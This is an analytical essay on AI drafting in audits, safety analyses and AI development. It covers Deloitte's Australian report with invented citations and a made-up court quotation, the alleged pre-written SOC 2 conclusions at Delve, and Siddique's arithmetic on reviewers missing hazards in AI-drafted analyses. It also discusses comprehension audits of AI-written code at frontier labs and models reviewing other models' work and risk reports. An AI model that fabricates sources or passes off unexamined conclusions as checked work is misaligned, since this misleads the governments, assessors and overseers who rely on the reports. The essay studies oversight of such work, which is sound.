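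The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US, doesn't seem to have published anything as detailed. A speaker at the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025) called for careful governance of AI, including its documentation, but argued against regulatory barriers. According to the law firm King & Spalding, George Botic, then acting chair, warned that AI could erode auditors' scepticism if it influenced their judgment without strong governance. Hood (2026) reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis* that Botic's successor, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job.

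Most audit firms assume that existing US standards let them use AI, but CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* points out that the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. PCAOB staff did issue guidance in late 2025 with examples of how to judge whether electronic information is reliable. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes an October 2026 practice aid in which the American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, warns that AI can distort evidence and judgments unless firms strengthen supervision and scepticism.

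Some firms suggested to PCAOB staff that they could in future also use AI to check whether audit documentation is complete, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB asked big firms how they're using generative AI*. Such a tool could catch a missing date or an unanswered review note. But if one model drafts a working paper to meet the documentation requirements and another checks it against them, the file can pass without anyone having thought about the estimates in it, such as a loss rate.

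### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

The best-known failure so far was in an assurance report, not an audit of accounts. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the rules and computer system the department uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. It published the 237-page report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report attributed a book to one of his colleagues that she had never written. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, the Associated Press reported. The report cited nonexistent academic work and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

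The department posted a corrected version in early October, which disclosed for the first time that the work had used a generative AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on Microsoft's Azure service. Ars Technica found that only 127 of the 141 sources originally listed remained. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors, so the evidence that AI invented the sources is strong but circumstantial.

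The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. That may be right, since Deloitte's staff could have examined the system properly and reached sound conclusions, with the false references added afterwards for support. But a reader takes a reference as a sign that somebody read the source and found that it supported the claim. If nobody did that for these references, the reader has reason to wonder what other work was skipped. Rudge thought the invented quotation was especially serious because it misstated the law to a government relying on the report.

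The disclosure settled little because it came after the errors were public. It described the model as part of a set of tools for comparing the system's code with its requirements, which doesn't explain how false references got into the text. The department had licensed and hosted those tools itself, so it may well have known that AI had some part in the work.

Neither Deloitte's review nor the department's caught the error, which anyone could have found by searching for the book. A fuller disclosure in July might have prompted someone to search, but checking the references would have worked without any disclosure. That check would not have shown whether the findings about the computer system were sound. For that, the department would have had to look at Deloitte's working papers or question the people who made the findings.

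### Delve and conclusions written in advance

Companies that handle other companies' data often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on their security controls. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for these reports. In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused it of generating the auditors' conclusions before any independent review of the evidence, and of supplying evidence of meetings and tests that never took place. The writer also alleged that reports for hundreds of clients had almost identical wording.

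Delve called the accusations misleading. According to TechCrunch, it said that it doesn't issue the reports and that independent, licensed auditors alone decide the final opinions. It also said that it gives clients templates to document their procedures, as its competitors do. The accusations come from one anonymous person, not a court or regulator.

Whoever is right, the dispute is about what a template contains. Audit firms have long reused the wording that describes a test, such as "select 25 new employees and check that each had a background check". A template becomes a problem, with or without AI, when it also contains the result. If it already reads "no exceptions noted", the auditor has to change it only if the evidence is bad, and an auditor who does nothing will produce a clean report.

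AI would make it harder to detect conclusions written before the evidence arrives. When hundreds of reports contain identical sentences, a reader with two of them can notice the repetition and become suspicious. A model could word every report differently and mention each client's own software and staff, so that each conclusion seemed to come from a separate examination. AI can also be used legitimately, to read the evidence once it arrives and then draft a conclusion for the auditor to check. The finished reports from the two methods might look much the same.

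A provenance record would be more useful here than it usually is for showing what an author understood. If the system saved the conclusion on 3 March and the client uploaded the evidence on 10 March, the conclusion cannot have come from that evidence. The auditor may still have examined the evidence on 11 March and found that the draft was right. A regulator could check whether this happens by looking at how often a firm's auditors change a drafted conclusion after the evidence comes in. If they almost never do, either the clients are unusually good or the auditors aren't examining the evidence properly, and the regulator could ask the auditors about a few files to find out which.

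## Safety analyses that an engineer checks but did not write

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and decide what to do about it. An auditor can compare a working paper with a bank statement, but engineers have no record of the accidents a new machine might cause, so they have to imagine them.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) uses the example of a robot that looks after elderly people at home. An engineer might write that the robot's arm could move unexpectedly and hit the user, give a faulty sensor as a possible cause, and add a limit on the arm's force. Siddique would rate the same movement as low severity in a supervised factory but critical in the home of somebody with dementia, who may not respond to a warning signal.

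The hazard analysis supports a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts as claims, arguments and evidence. The company might claim that the arm cannot injure the user, offer measurements of the arm's force as evidence, and argue that the tests covered every position from which the arm can reach a person. An independent assessor or a regulator then decides whether to accept the case.

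According to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator sets a goal, and the company, which knows its own system best, shows how it meets that goal. This works only if somebody at the company has thought hard about the system. Habli and colleagues therefore treat a safety case as a way of thinking about safety as well as a document. They acknowledge, however, that little robust evidence exists for how well safety cases work.

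### Why a missing hazard is hard to find

If the hazard analysis lists the arm's stopping distance as 5 centimetres and it is really 20, a test will reveal the mistake. But leaving out a hazard, such as a confused user grabbing the arm while the robot is lifting them, doesn't make any sentence in the analysis false, so an assessor has to think of it unprompted. The assessor has usually spent much less time with the robot than its engineers have.

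A safety case can also truthfully state that the company has dealt with all identified hazards, no matter how many others the engineers failed to identify.

Siddique points out that before a system is in use, nobody can verify that its hazard analysis is complete. Comparing it with another expert's version doesn't settle the matter, because five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes). A company can test whether a safeguard works, but it can't test for hazards that nobody has thought of. Assessors therefore judge an analysis largely by who did it and how.

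### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case had been completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that proper work on the safety case would have prevented the loss.

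Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's executive summary. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis for a project team at the Ministry of Defence. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell the team how many it had left that way. Among them was Hazard H73, the risk of fire from a pipe. The project team signed off the reports without reading them carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". The inquiry found that the team had "outsourced its thinking". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading any of the reports.

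In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He had found similar faults in other military safety cases. Secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them from a standard format. Auditors tended to check whether the process had been followed, not whether the content was right.

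So people can write a safety analysis without thinking it through. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave's remedy was largely to change who writes safety cases. He wanted them to be shorter and written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on aircraft safety cases, still uses the Nimrod to teach common pitfalls.

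H73 was listed in the analysis, however, and marked "Open", so any attentive reader would have seen that the work was unfinished. An AI model asked to complete the same list would probably give every hazard a plausible cause, rating and safeguard, so even a careful reviewer may not get the obvious warning that the Nimrod's reviewers ignored.

### Four ways a draft can narrow a reviewer's thinking

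Siddique is concerned with engineers who, unlike the Nimrod's reviewers, do read the analysis they are checking. When an AI has drafted a hazard analysis, these engineers find fewer of the missing hazards than they would have found by starting from a blank page. He calls this effect the "competence shadow", attributes it to four mechanisms, and represents each with a number.

| Mechanism | What happens to the engineer | Assumed value |
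|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Thinks of more hazards like those on the AI's list, and fewer of other kinds | 80% of possible hazards remain within reach |
| Attention | Spends most of the review checking the hazards on the list | 30% of the effort is left for finding others |
| Confidence | Doubts a hazard that the AI did not mention, and may drop it | 70% of such finds survive |
| Time | Gets a shorter schedule because managers saw the AI finish in minutes | 60% of the time remains |

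With the robot, scope framing might mean that the AI lists collisions and motor faults, and the engineer then thinks of more collisions and motor faults but not of how a person with dementia behaves. Automation bias is part of this, but an engineer can avoid accepting wrong entries and still have little time to look for missing ones.

In Siddique's model, the four numbers are multiplied together, which leaves the engineer with only about 10% of their usual ability to find hazards that the AI missed (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1008). He chose the values to illustrate the theory, drawing on research about automation in other fields, and nobody has measured them among safety engineers. Multiplying them is also an assumption. A tight schedule may be why an engineer spends so little effort on exploring, in which case multiplying counts part of the same loss twice.

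### The arithmetic of AI drafting and human review

Suppose an AI drafts the hazard analysis and one engineer reviews it. Siddique's formula for the share of hazards that end up in the analysis is

```
a + (1 − a) × s × h
```

where *a* is the share that the AI finds, *h* is the share that the engineer would find working alone, and *s* is the part of that ability that survives the four mechanisms.

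In his example, the AI finds 65% of the hazards and the engineer alone would find 85%. If there are 100 hazards, the AI misses 35. The engineer would normally find about 30 of those, but now finds only about 3 (35 × 0.1008 × 0.85). The finished analysis contains 68 hazards, so the company would have done better without the AI, because the engineer alone would have found 85.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumed numbers. If the engineer reviewed the draft with undiminished ability, the engineer and the AI together would find about 95 hazards. They would find as many as the engineer working alone if the engineer kept about 67% of their ability to find what the AI missed. Whether AI drafting helps therefore depends on whether reviewers keep more than that, and Siddique's guess is that they keep 10%.

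Siddique also calculates how good the AI must be for this arrangement to do no harm. He puts the threshold at 74%, but his formula gives about 84%. An AI that found 74% would bring the total to only about 76%, well short of the engineer's 85%. The correction strengthens his warning, since the AI must be nearly as good as the engineer before it can safely go first.

### Letting the engineer go first

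Siddique compares AI drafting with three other ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI drafts and one engineer reviews | 68% |
| Independent lists | Three engineers and the AI work separately, then a lead engineer combines their lists | 88% |
| AI for paperwork | Engineers do the analysis, and the AI formats it and checks it against standards | 84% |
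| Engineer first | One engineer writes an analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The 68% for AI first and the 88% for independent lists are not directly comparable, because the first uses one engineer and the second uses three. If three engineers separately reviewed the AI's draft, the 68% would rise to about 73%. The AI adds almost nothing to the 88%, because the formula assumes that 12% of hazards are in blind spots everyone shares, and three engineers alone find nearly all the rest. For one engineer and an AI, the formula gives 84%, which is less than the 85% the engineer would find alone. A combined list can't contain fewer hazards than either original list, so the formula needs correcting.

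If the engineer lists hazards before seeing the AI's analysis, the engineer finds 85 of the 100, which leaves 15. The AI would find 65% of those if it worked freely, but Siddique assumes that seeing the engineer's list narrows its search by 30%, and that the engineer accepts 70% of its valid suggestions. That adds about 5 hazards (15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7), for a total of about 90.

But Siddique calculates the 90% without shortening the schedule, whereas his 68% includes a 40% cut in the engineer's time. His own description of the engineer-first arrangement says that time pressure applies to the engineer's initial analysis. Applying his formulas with and without the cut gives a different picture:

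| | Full time | 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 51% |
| AI first, then one engineer | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer first, then AI | 90% | 67% |

The order makes a large difference if the engineer keeps the full schedule, and hardly any if the company cuts it. A rushed engineer does better with an AI draft than alone. The model probably overestimates the harm of a shorter schedule, because engineers are likely to find the obvious hazards early and fewer in the last few hours. Still, a company that has the engineer go first and then shortens the schedule may lose most of the benefit.

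The formulas also count every hazard equally and ignore false ones. A list that contains 90% of the hazards but omits a fire like the Nimrod's is worse than one that contains 80% and includes it. If an AI suggests 500 hazards and only 20 are real, the engineer will spend time ruling out the other 480, and the formulas don't include that time.

### When the AI is better than the engineer

Siddique thinks that on most safety analysis tasks, current models are not good enough for AI drafting to do no harm. That judgment will soon be out of date. If the AI found 92% of hazards and everything else in the example stayed the same, AI drafting with one reviewer would yield about 93%, well above the engineer's 85%. The engineer-first arrangement would yield slightly less, 92%, because the engineer rejects some of the AI's good suggestions.

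Somebody who cares only about the robot's users should prefer the 93% analysis. But the AI supplied 92 of its 93 hazards, so an assessor who reads it learns a lot about the model and almost nothing about the engineer. The engineer still signed the analysis, and the company will expect the engineer to notice if a later design change makes one of the safeguards useless.

Companies that rely on the same model may all overlook the same hazards, just as referees who use the same model can all miss the same flaw in a paper. If each company relied on its own engineers, an accident at one might involve a hazard that another had already dealt with.

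A company can avoid some of this by having the AI and the engineer work separately before either sees the other's list. In Siddique's engineer-first formula, an AI that finds 92% and doesn't see the engineer's work raises the total to about 95%. The assessor can also see what the engineer thought of unaided. But this takes the engineer's full working time, which the company probably hoped to save by using AI.

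### Measuring AI-generated hazard analyses

Siddique calls for experiments in which safety engineers do the same analysis under each arrangement. No such experiment seems to have been published yet, so the evidence covers only parts of the problem, such as how good AI-generated analyses are.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases from real car projects and set aside 1,000 of them to test nine models. In each case, a car accelerates when it shouldn't, in a situation with details such as speed, road layout and weather. Under the car industry's safety standard, engineers rate how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt, and whether the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the later engineering must be.

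The models almost always identified who was at risk, but they were poor at setting the safety level. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. The models' descriptions of how the accident would unfold also matched the experts' poorly, with a best score of 0.200 out of 1, often because they left out an important feature of the situation. A draft can therefore name the right people and sound plausible but still assign the wrong safety level, which determines how much protection those people receive.

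Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made one dangerous mistake much more common. Of the cases that experts thought needed special safety measures, the models classified 14.9% as needing none, and this rose to 41.0% when they wrote out their reasoning. A reviewer might well have found those answers more convincing because they came with an explanation.

The models in the study are weaker than the best ones now available. The researchers also told them what had gone wrong with the car, so the study is mainly about describing and rating a hazard, not finding one that nobody has mentioned.

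*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) tests something closer to finding hazards. It uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method in which engineers list every command that a person or computer can give to a system and ask how each could be unsafe. When the researchers queried the models several times, the share of expected items the models found (recall) levelled off at around 92%. That is above both the 65% in Siddique's example and the corrected threshold of 84%. But the models worked from a single document describing the system. An engineer who has watched elderly people use a robot knows things that no document mentions, and a score based on the document can't show whether the AI would identify them.

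A tool can turn some omissions into statements that a reviewer can check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates four empty slots for every command, one for each way a command can be unsafe. The AI has to fill each slot with a hazard or a reason why none applies. If it writes that stopping a robot too late could never hurt anyone, the reviewer can see the claim and disagree. The slots don't help if the AI overlooks a whole source of commands, such as a relative who can control the robot by phone, because the tool won't have created any for those commands.

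Using another AI as the reviewer does not yet fully solve the problem. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) had four models review safety cases and found that they could detect and describe some problems, but also made things up and often gave comments too generic to be useful. The models have since improved, but generic comments are a particular weakness here because a missing hazard is usually specific to one system.

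### A human analysis with AI as challenger

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) work on software that plans radiation treatment for cancer patients. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, they describe how experts first analysed this software twice, listing possible failures and scoring each for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The larger analysis listed 290 possible failures. Team members, each with their own approach, then used four AI models to look for more.

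The models produced 190 suggestions. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 failures that the earlier analyses had not included. By this count, the experts had already found about four-fifths of the failures now known, close to the 85% that Siddique assumes. The true share is lower if some failures remain undiscovered.

Most of the new failures were minor, but three exceeded the team's threshold for high risk, and all three were about people. In the worst, users skip the quality checks because they assume that the software or a colleague has already done them. In another, staff leave the responsibility to someone else without saying so. In the third, nobody is assigned to check the outlines of organs and tumours that the software draws. The hospital could have the same problem as a company whose engineer and assessor each assume the other has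 examined an AI draft.

The team scored the risks without looking at the models' scores, which were about three times as high on average (110 against 36). If the team had started from the AI's scores, its own might have been higher, and the three serious failures would have stood out less. The study shows that an AI can add to a thorough human analysis, but not that it did better than another meeting of experts would have, because no such meeting was held for comparison.

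There is also an argument for letting the AI go first. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests that AI can counteract an engineer's confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports one's existing view. The Nimrod's analysts were convinced that the aircraft was safe, and an outsider's draft might have made them question that. But an AI could do the same by challenging the engineer's finished list, without influencing what the engineer looks for while writing it.

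### How people review what an AI suggests

In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated a quantity and saw a possibly misleading number, called an anchor, either before or after the relevant information. On average, estimates were 68% of the way from the anchor to the true value when participants saw the anchor afterwards and 51% when they saw it first, so the anchor influenced them more when it came first. This supports Siddique's view that the order matters, at least for numbers such as a severity rating, though thinking of a missing hazard is a different task.

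In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each error they flagged. Paying a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference, while people sceptical of AI caught more errors. An engineer has a similar reason to accept a draft hazard list as it stands. Approving the list takes no further work, but adding a hazard means rating it, designing a safeguard and arranging tests.

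Not all the evidence supports Siddique. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), 800 people prepared for a humanitarian negotiation with or without AI. Those with AI covered more of the important points than those who only read the documents. People who received a completed AI analysis did about as well as people who built one with the AI step by step, so starting with the AI's full draft did no detectable harm.

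However, Ma and colleagues did not recruit professional negotiators, and people who would find little on their own have little to lose from an AI draft. Under Siddique's formula, an AI that finds 65% of hazards is likewise a clear improvement on a reviewer who would find only 40% alone. Ma's participants also kept their AI material while they answered the questions, so their scores partly reflect what the AI wrote.

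One result does resemble the competence shadow. The AI-supported interfaces that followed a professional checklist improved several parts of people's preparation, but not how well they covered the risks in the deal they would propose. Participants also rarely asked the AI to verify or challenge its analysis. Ma and colleagues relate this to earlier research on decision aids, which found that people focus on the information an aid includes and overlook what it leaves out.

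*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) warns that AI could lead developers without safety training to produce superficial analyses. The researchers used AI to explore thousands of hazards, more than a team could easily list by hand. But Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases that buried the main dangers among trivial ones, and an assessor who receives thousands of hazards may not get to the most important one.

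### A reactor licensing chapter in one day

In 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had written a 208-page document equivalent to part of a reactor licence application. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the work took about a day, while a team usually needs four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the document thought it was about what one would expect of a first draft.

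Experts had already written the safety analyses, and Gordian only converted them into the form the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires, with a citation for each statement. In Siddique's terms, this is close to using AI for paperwork, which does little harm as long as the AI isn't used to make engineering judgments. A reviewer can also compare the chapter with the experts' originals.

Gordian had some difficulty distinguishing the safety limit for a quantity from its normal operating range. If a reactor usually runs at 700°C and must never exceed 900°C, confusing the two figures changes the safety case, not just its format. But the DOE reports that the tool was good at finding missing or inconsistent information in the source documents, which several rounds of human review might have overlooked.

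In the longer term, the DOE wants AI to write drafts and experts to refine and review them. It envisions using the same system to produce preliminary safety analyses, the kind of document that experts wrote for this demonstration. Reviewers would then have no independent human analysis to compare with the AI's, which is the arrangement Siddique considers most dangerous.

Engineers are likely to check these analyses under time pressure. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, contrasts the seven years and $500 million associated with an earlier reactor design, NuScale's, with the 18 months that a presidential order now allows. AI drafting could improve the analysis if engineers spend the weeks they save looking for missing hazards, but if the schedule gets shorter instead, the analysis may get worse without the finished document showing it.

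The NRC says it wants to advance the "safe, effective, and responsible use of AI". It describes its own uses of AI, such as helping to review applications to renew a licence or raise a reactor's output. It does not appear to have published a position on applications that AI has drafted. The DOE's team is seeking a formal working group with the NRC on the subject.

AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that AI has no place in this work because licensing requires an operator to show that it controls the risks and to take responsibility for them, and generative AI makes mistakes more likely. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) partly supports this objection. In its tests of AI-drafted requests to amend reactor licences, models still fabricated information, and letting them retrieve relevant documents did not measurably improve the drafts. Gordian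 uses a form of retrieval to reduce fabrication, though for a different task.

A complete ban would also rule out uses where experts have done the analysis and can check every sentence against it. The objection is stronger for AI-drafted safety analyses, because an operator can hardly show that it understands its risks by submitting a list of risks that a model identified.

The NRC can already find out more through audits and formal requests for information. Dave shows from more than 1,200 documents that these make up much of its contact with applicants. An applicant can have AI draft the written answers, so talking with the engineers during an audit is probably the better test.

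### Three questions for an assessor

Two hazard analyses can look identical even though an engineer thought through one of them and only edited the other. Siddique suggests that assessors ask the company about three things:

1. Which arrangement did it use for each part of the analysis?
2. If AI drafted a part and people reviewed it, what evidence is there that the AI is good enough at comparable work?
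3. Where did the safety claims come from, and did people do more than edit the AI's text?

A company can support its answer about the arrangement with a dated copy of the engineer's own list, saved before the AI produced anything. Tetteh and colleagues also want tools to log every call to a model and the engineer's reason for overriding any failed check. The log would show when the AI began work, but not whether the engineer had already consulted a different chatbot.

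Evidence about the AI's ability is harder to get, because nobody knows how many hazards a new system has. A company could test the AI on older products in which accidents later revealed hidden hazards, provided that the model's training data did not describe them. Siddique's printed threshold of 74% is too low for an assessor to use. Under his other assumptions, even with an AI that finds 80% of hazards, the analysis would cover only about 82% of them, fewer than the engineer would find alone.

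To find out where the claims came from, the assessor can ask the engineer which hazards they added, which of the AI's they rejected, and why. The assessor can also raise a situation that the analysis doesn't mention, such as a user with dementia unplugging the robot while it lifts them. An engineer who knows the robot should be able to say what the arm would do when the power fails, even if they had never thought of that hazard.

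## Asking AI developers to explain the work they approved

A safety assessor can ask a robot's engineer what the arm does when the power fails, but an assessor who asks a similar question at a company that builds the most advanced AI models may find that the engineer never read the code.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and overstate the gain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human labour.

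Some of the people who approve this work say they hardly read it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement on AI risk, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague, roon, wrote that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier, but that researchers now have to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first produced. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

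Three people are too few to show what is normal at either company. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's code, though it also has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi infers from a later company document that people no longer do most of the reviewing.

The companies' other figures don't show how much people understand. Anthropic reports that staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they used to, but this may be because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because staff notice fewer of them. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks. Another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and a session could count as a success only if it needed no corrections. Engineers who don't look closely will make fewer corrections, which could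 raise the success rate.

### Safety claims that depend on AI's work

AI companies publish assessments of how dangerous their models are. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model acting against its developers' intentions, from very low to low. Outsiders can't repeat most of the work behind such ratings, so they depend on the company's staff having understood it.

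The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a good example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, filters that should have stopped Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on its conversations with outside contractors. To check for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

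Nobody could have read 133 million exchanges, so using a model was sensible. But the conclusion depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous conversation, and someone at Anthropic needs to know that rate before they can vouch for the sentence in the report.

Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reviewed the report. The company gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or needlessly redacted anything. Claude declared its conflict of interest at the start of the review, which took 24 minutes. It called the section it reviewed candid, but objected that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic printed the criticisms and called them fair.

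This tells readers a good deal about Claude's part as a reviewer, but The Next Web doesn't mention whether Claude also drafted any of the report. OpenAI's account of its researchers' AI use doesn't cover how the company writes its safety reports. So readers can't tell from either account whether a person or a model first wrote the argument that a given risk is low.

Outside reviewers sometimes check these arguments. For a risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave extra evidence to an internal team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both agreed with the company's rating but doubted some of the reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. A trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report,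 but it did not. Such reviews examine the company's argument and evidence, but they don't establish whether the people who approved the underlying experiments could explain them.

### Human review in public AI projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (October 2026) propose that AI companies test whether their developers can explain the work they approved. They could not measure human review inside the leading companies, so they studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before programming agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. To identify AI-written changes, they looked for traces such as a line in the commit message naming the tool. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a trace. The true share is higher because some tools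 leave none.

AI-written changes were less likely than others to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the researchers weight repositories by their number of regular contributors rather than their number of changes. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from repositories where a few people merge many changes, rather than from a general habit of merging AI code without human review. A study of a single company by He and colleagues also found that the AI label made little difference to whether a change got a human review.

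Reviewers also commented less, whoever wrote the code. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the study's totals:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines reviewed | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

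The study's most striking result is that comments per line fell by more than half, but much of that drop comes from changes having grown longer. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter, and AI-written changes got as many as the rest. Longer changes presumably need more discussion, so even the smaller drop is some evidence that reviewers are giving each line less attention. But the line counts include files that a program generated automatically, which hardly anyone would comment on.

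The table leaves out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. The decline was smaller in repositories that were active throughout this period. The researchers did not check whether AI had written the changes.

Bodkin and colleagues treat all these figures as reasons to look more closely, not as measurements of understanding. A reviewer can study a change for an hour and write nothing. Public projects may also differ from those at the companies that train the most advanced models, which keep most of their code and reviews private.

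### How a comprehension audit would work

Suppose a team at an AI company has agents build a filter that removes dangerous biology from a model's training data. Over six weeks, the agents make hundreds of commits. A comprehension audit treats the whole filter as one contribution. The people who directed the work and accepted the result must explain it, however little of the code they typed.

The auditors work inside the company for months, following its projects and choosing which contributions to examine. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or something looks wrong, such as a team's output tripling while its review comments fall. They read the code, the experiments and the records of decisions before they tell the team anything. They may use AI to prepare, but must understand the work well enough to question the people responsible for it. If they didn't pick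 the contribution at random, they can stop there when the records show that the team was closely involved or the risk is low.

The team then gets notice of a meeting. The notice should be too short for anyone to catch up on work they never understood. If no meeting takes place by the deadline, the contribution goes on hold.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display parts of their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. If they learned an answer only after finishing the work, they have to say so. The depth of understanding they need varies with the subject:

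| Depth | Subjects | A question about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, why the team made its choices | What does it do with a textbook that has one dangerous page? |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | How much dangerous text got through in testing, and how did you measure it? |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the causes of its behaviour | Why can the trained model still answer some of these questions? (The team may not know.) |

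Each important aspect of the work must have at least one person who can answer for it, but nobody has to know everything. Mirończuk proposed much the same rule for scientific papers.

A team can pass, fail, or pass on condition that it fills a gap in its understanding by a deadline. A single critical gap means the team fails. The company must then stop releasing anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team shows the auditors that it understands the work. If a team fails repeatedly, its whole unit loses the authority to release, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. To encourage people to be honest about what they don't know, the results must not count against individuals in performance reviews.

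The team or its managers can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team would have time to study before a new one.

Bodkin and colleagues include two invented examples, and disclose that Claude wrote them and they edited them. In one, a team has built a system that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens when a training run stops early, and the leader says the system excludes it. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether one ever has, and the team fails the audit.

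Every change in the example had passed its tests and been reviewed. A good reviewer, human or AI, might still have found the fault in the code. The audit's contribution was to show that the leader was confidently wrong about how the system worked, which matters for everything else he has approved.

### How many audits are enough

If a share *p* of a company's contributions would fail, one randomly chosen audit passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* audits all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a probability *d* of finding at least one failure, the auditors need

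```
n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p)
```

audits, rounded up. With a failure rate of 25% and a target of 99%, the formula gives 16.01, so the company needs 17. If only 5% of contributions would fail, it needs 90.

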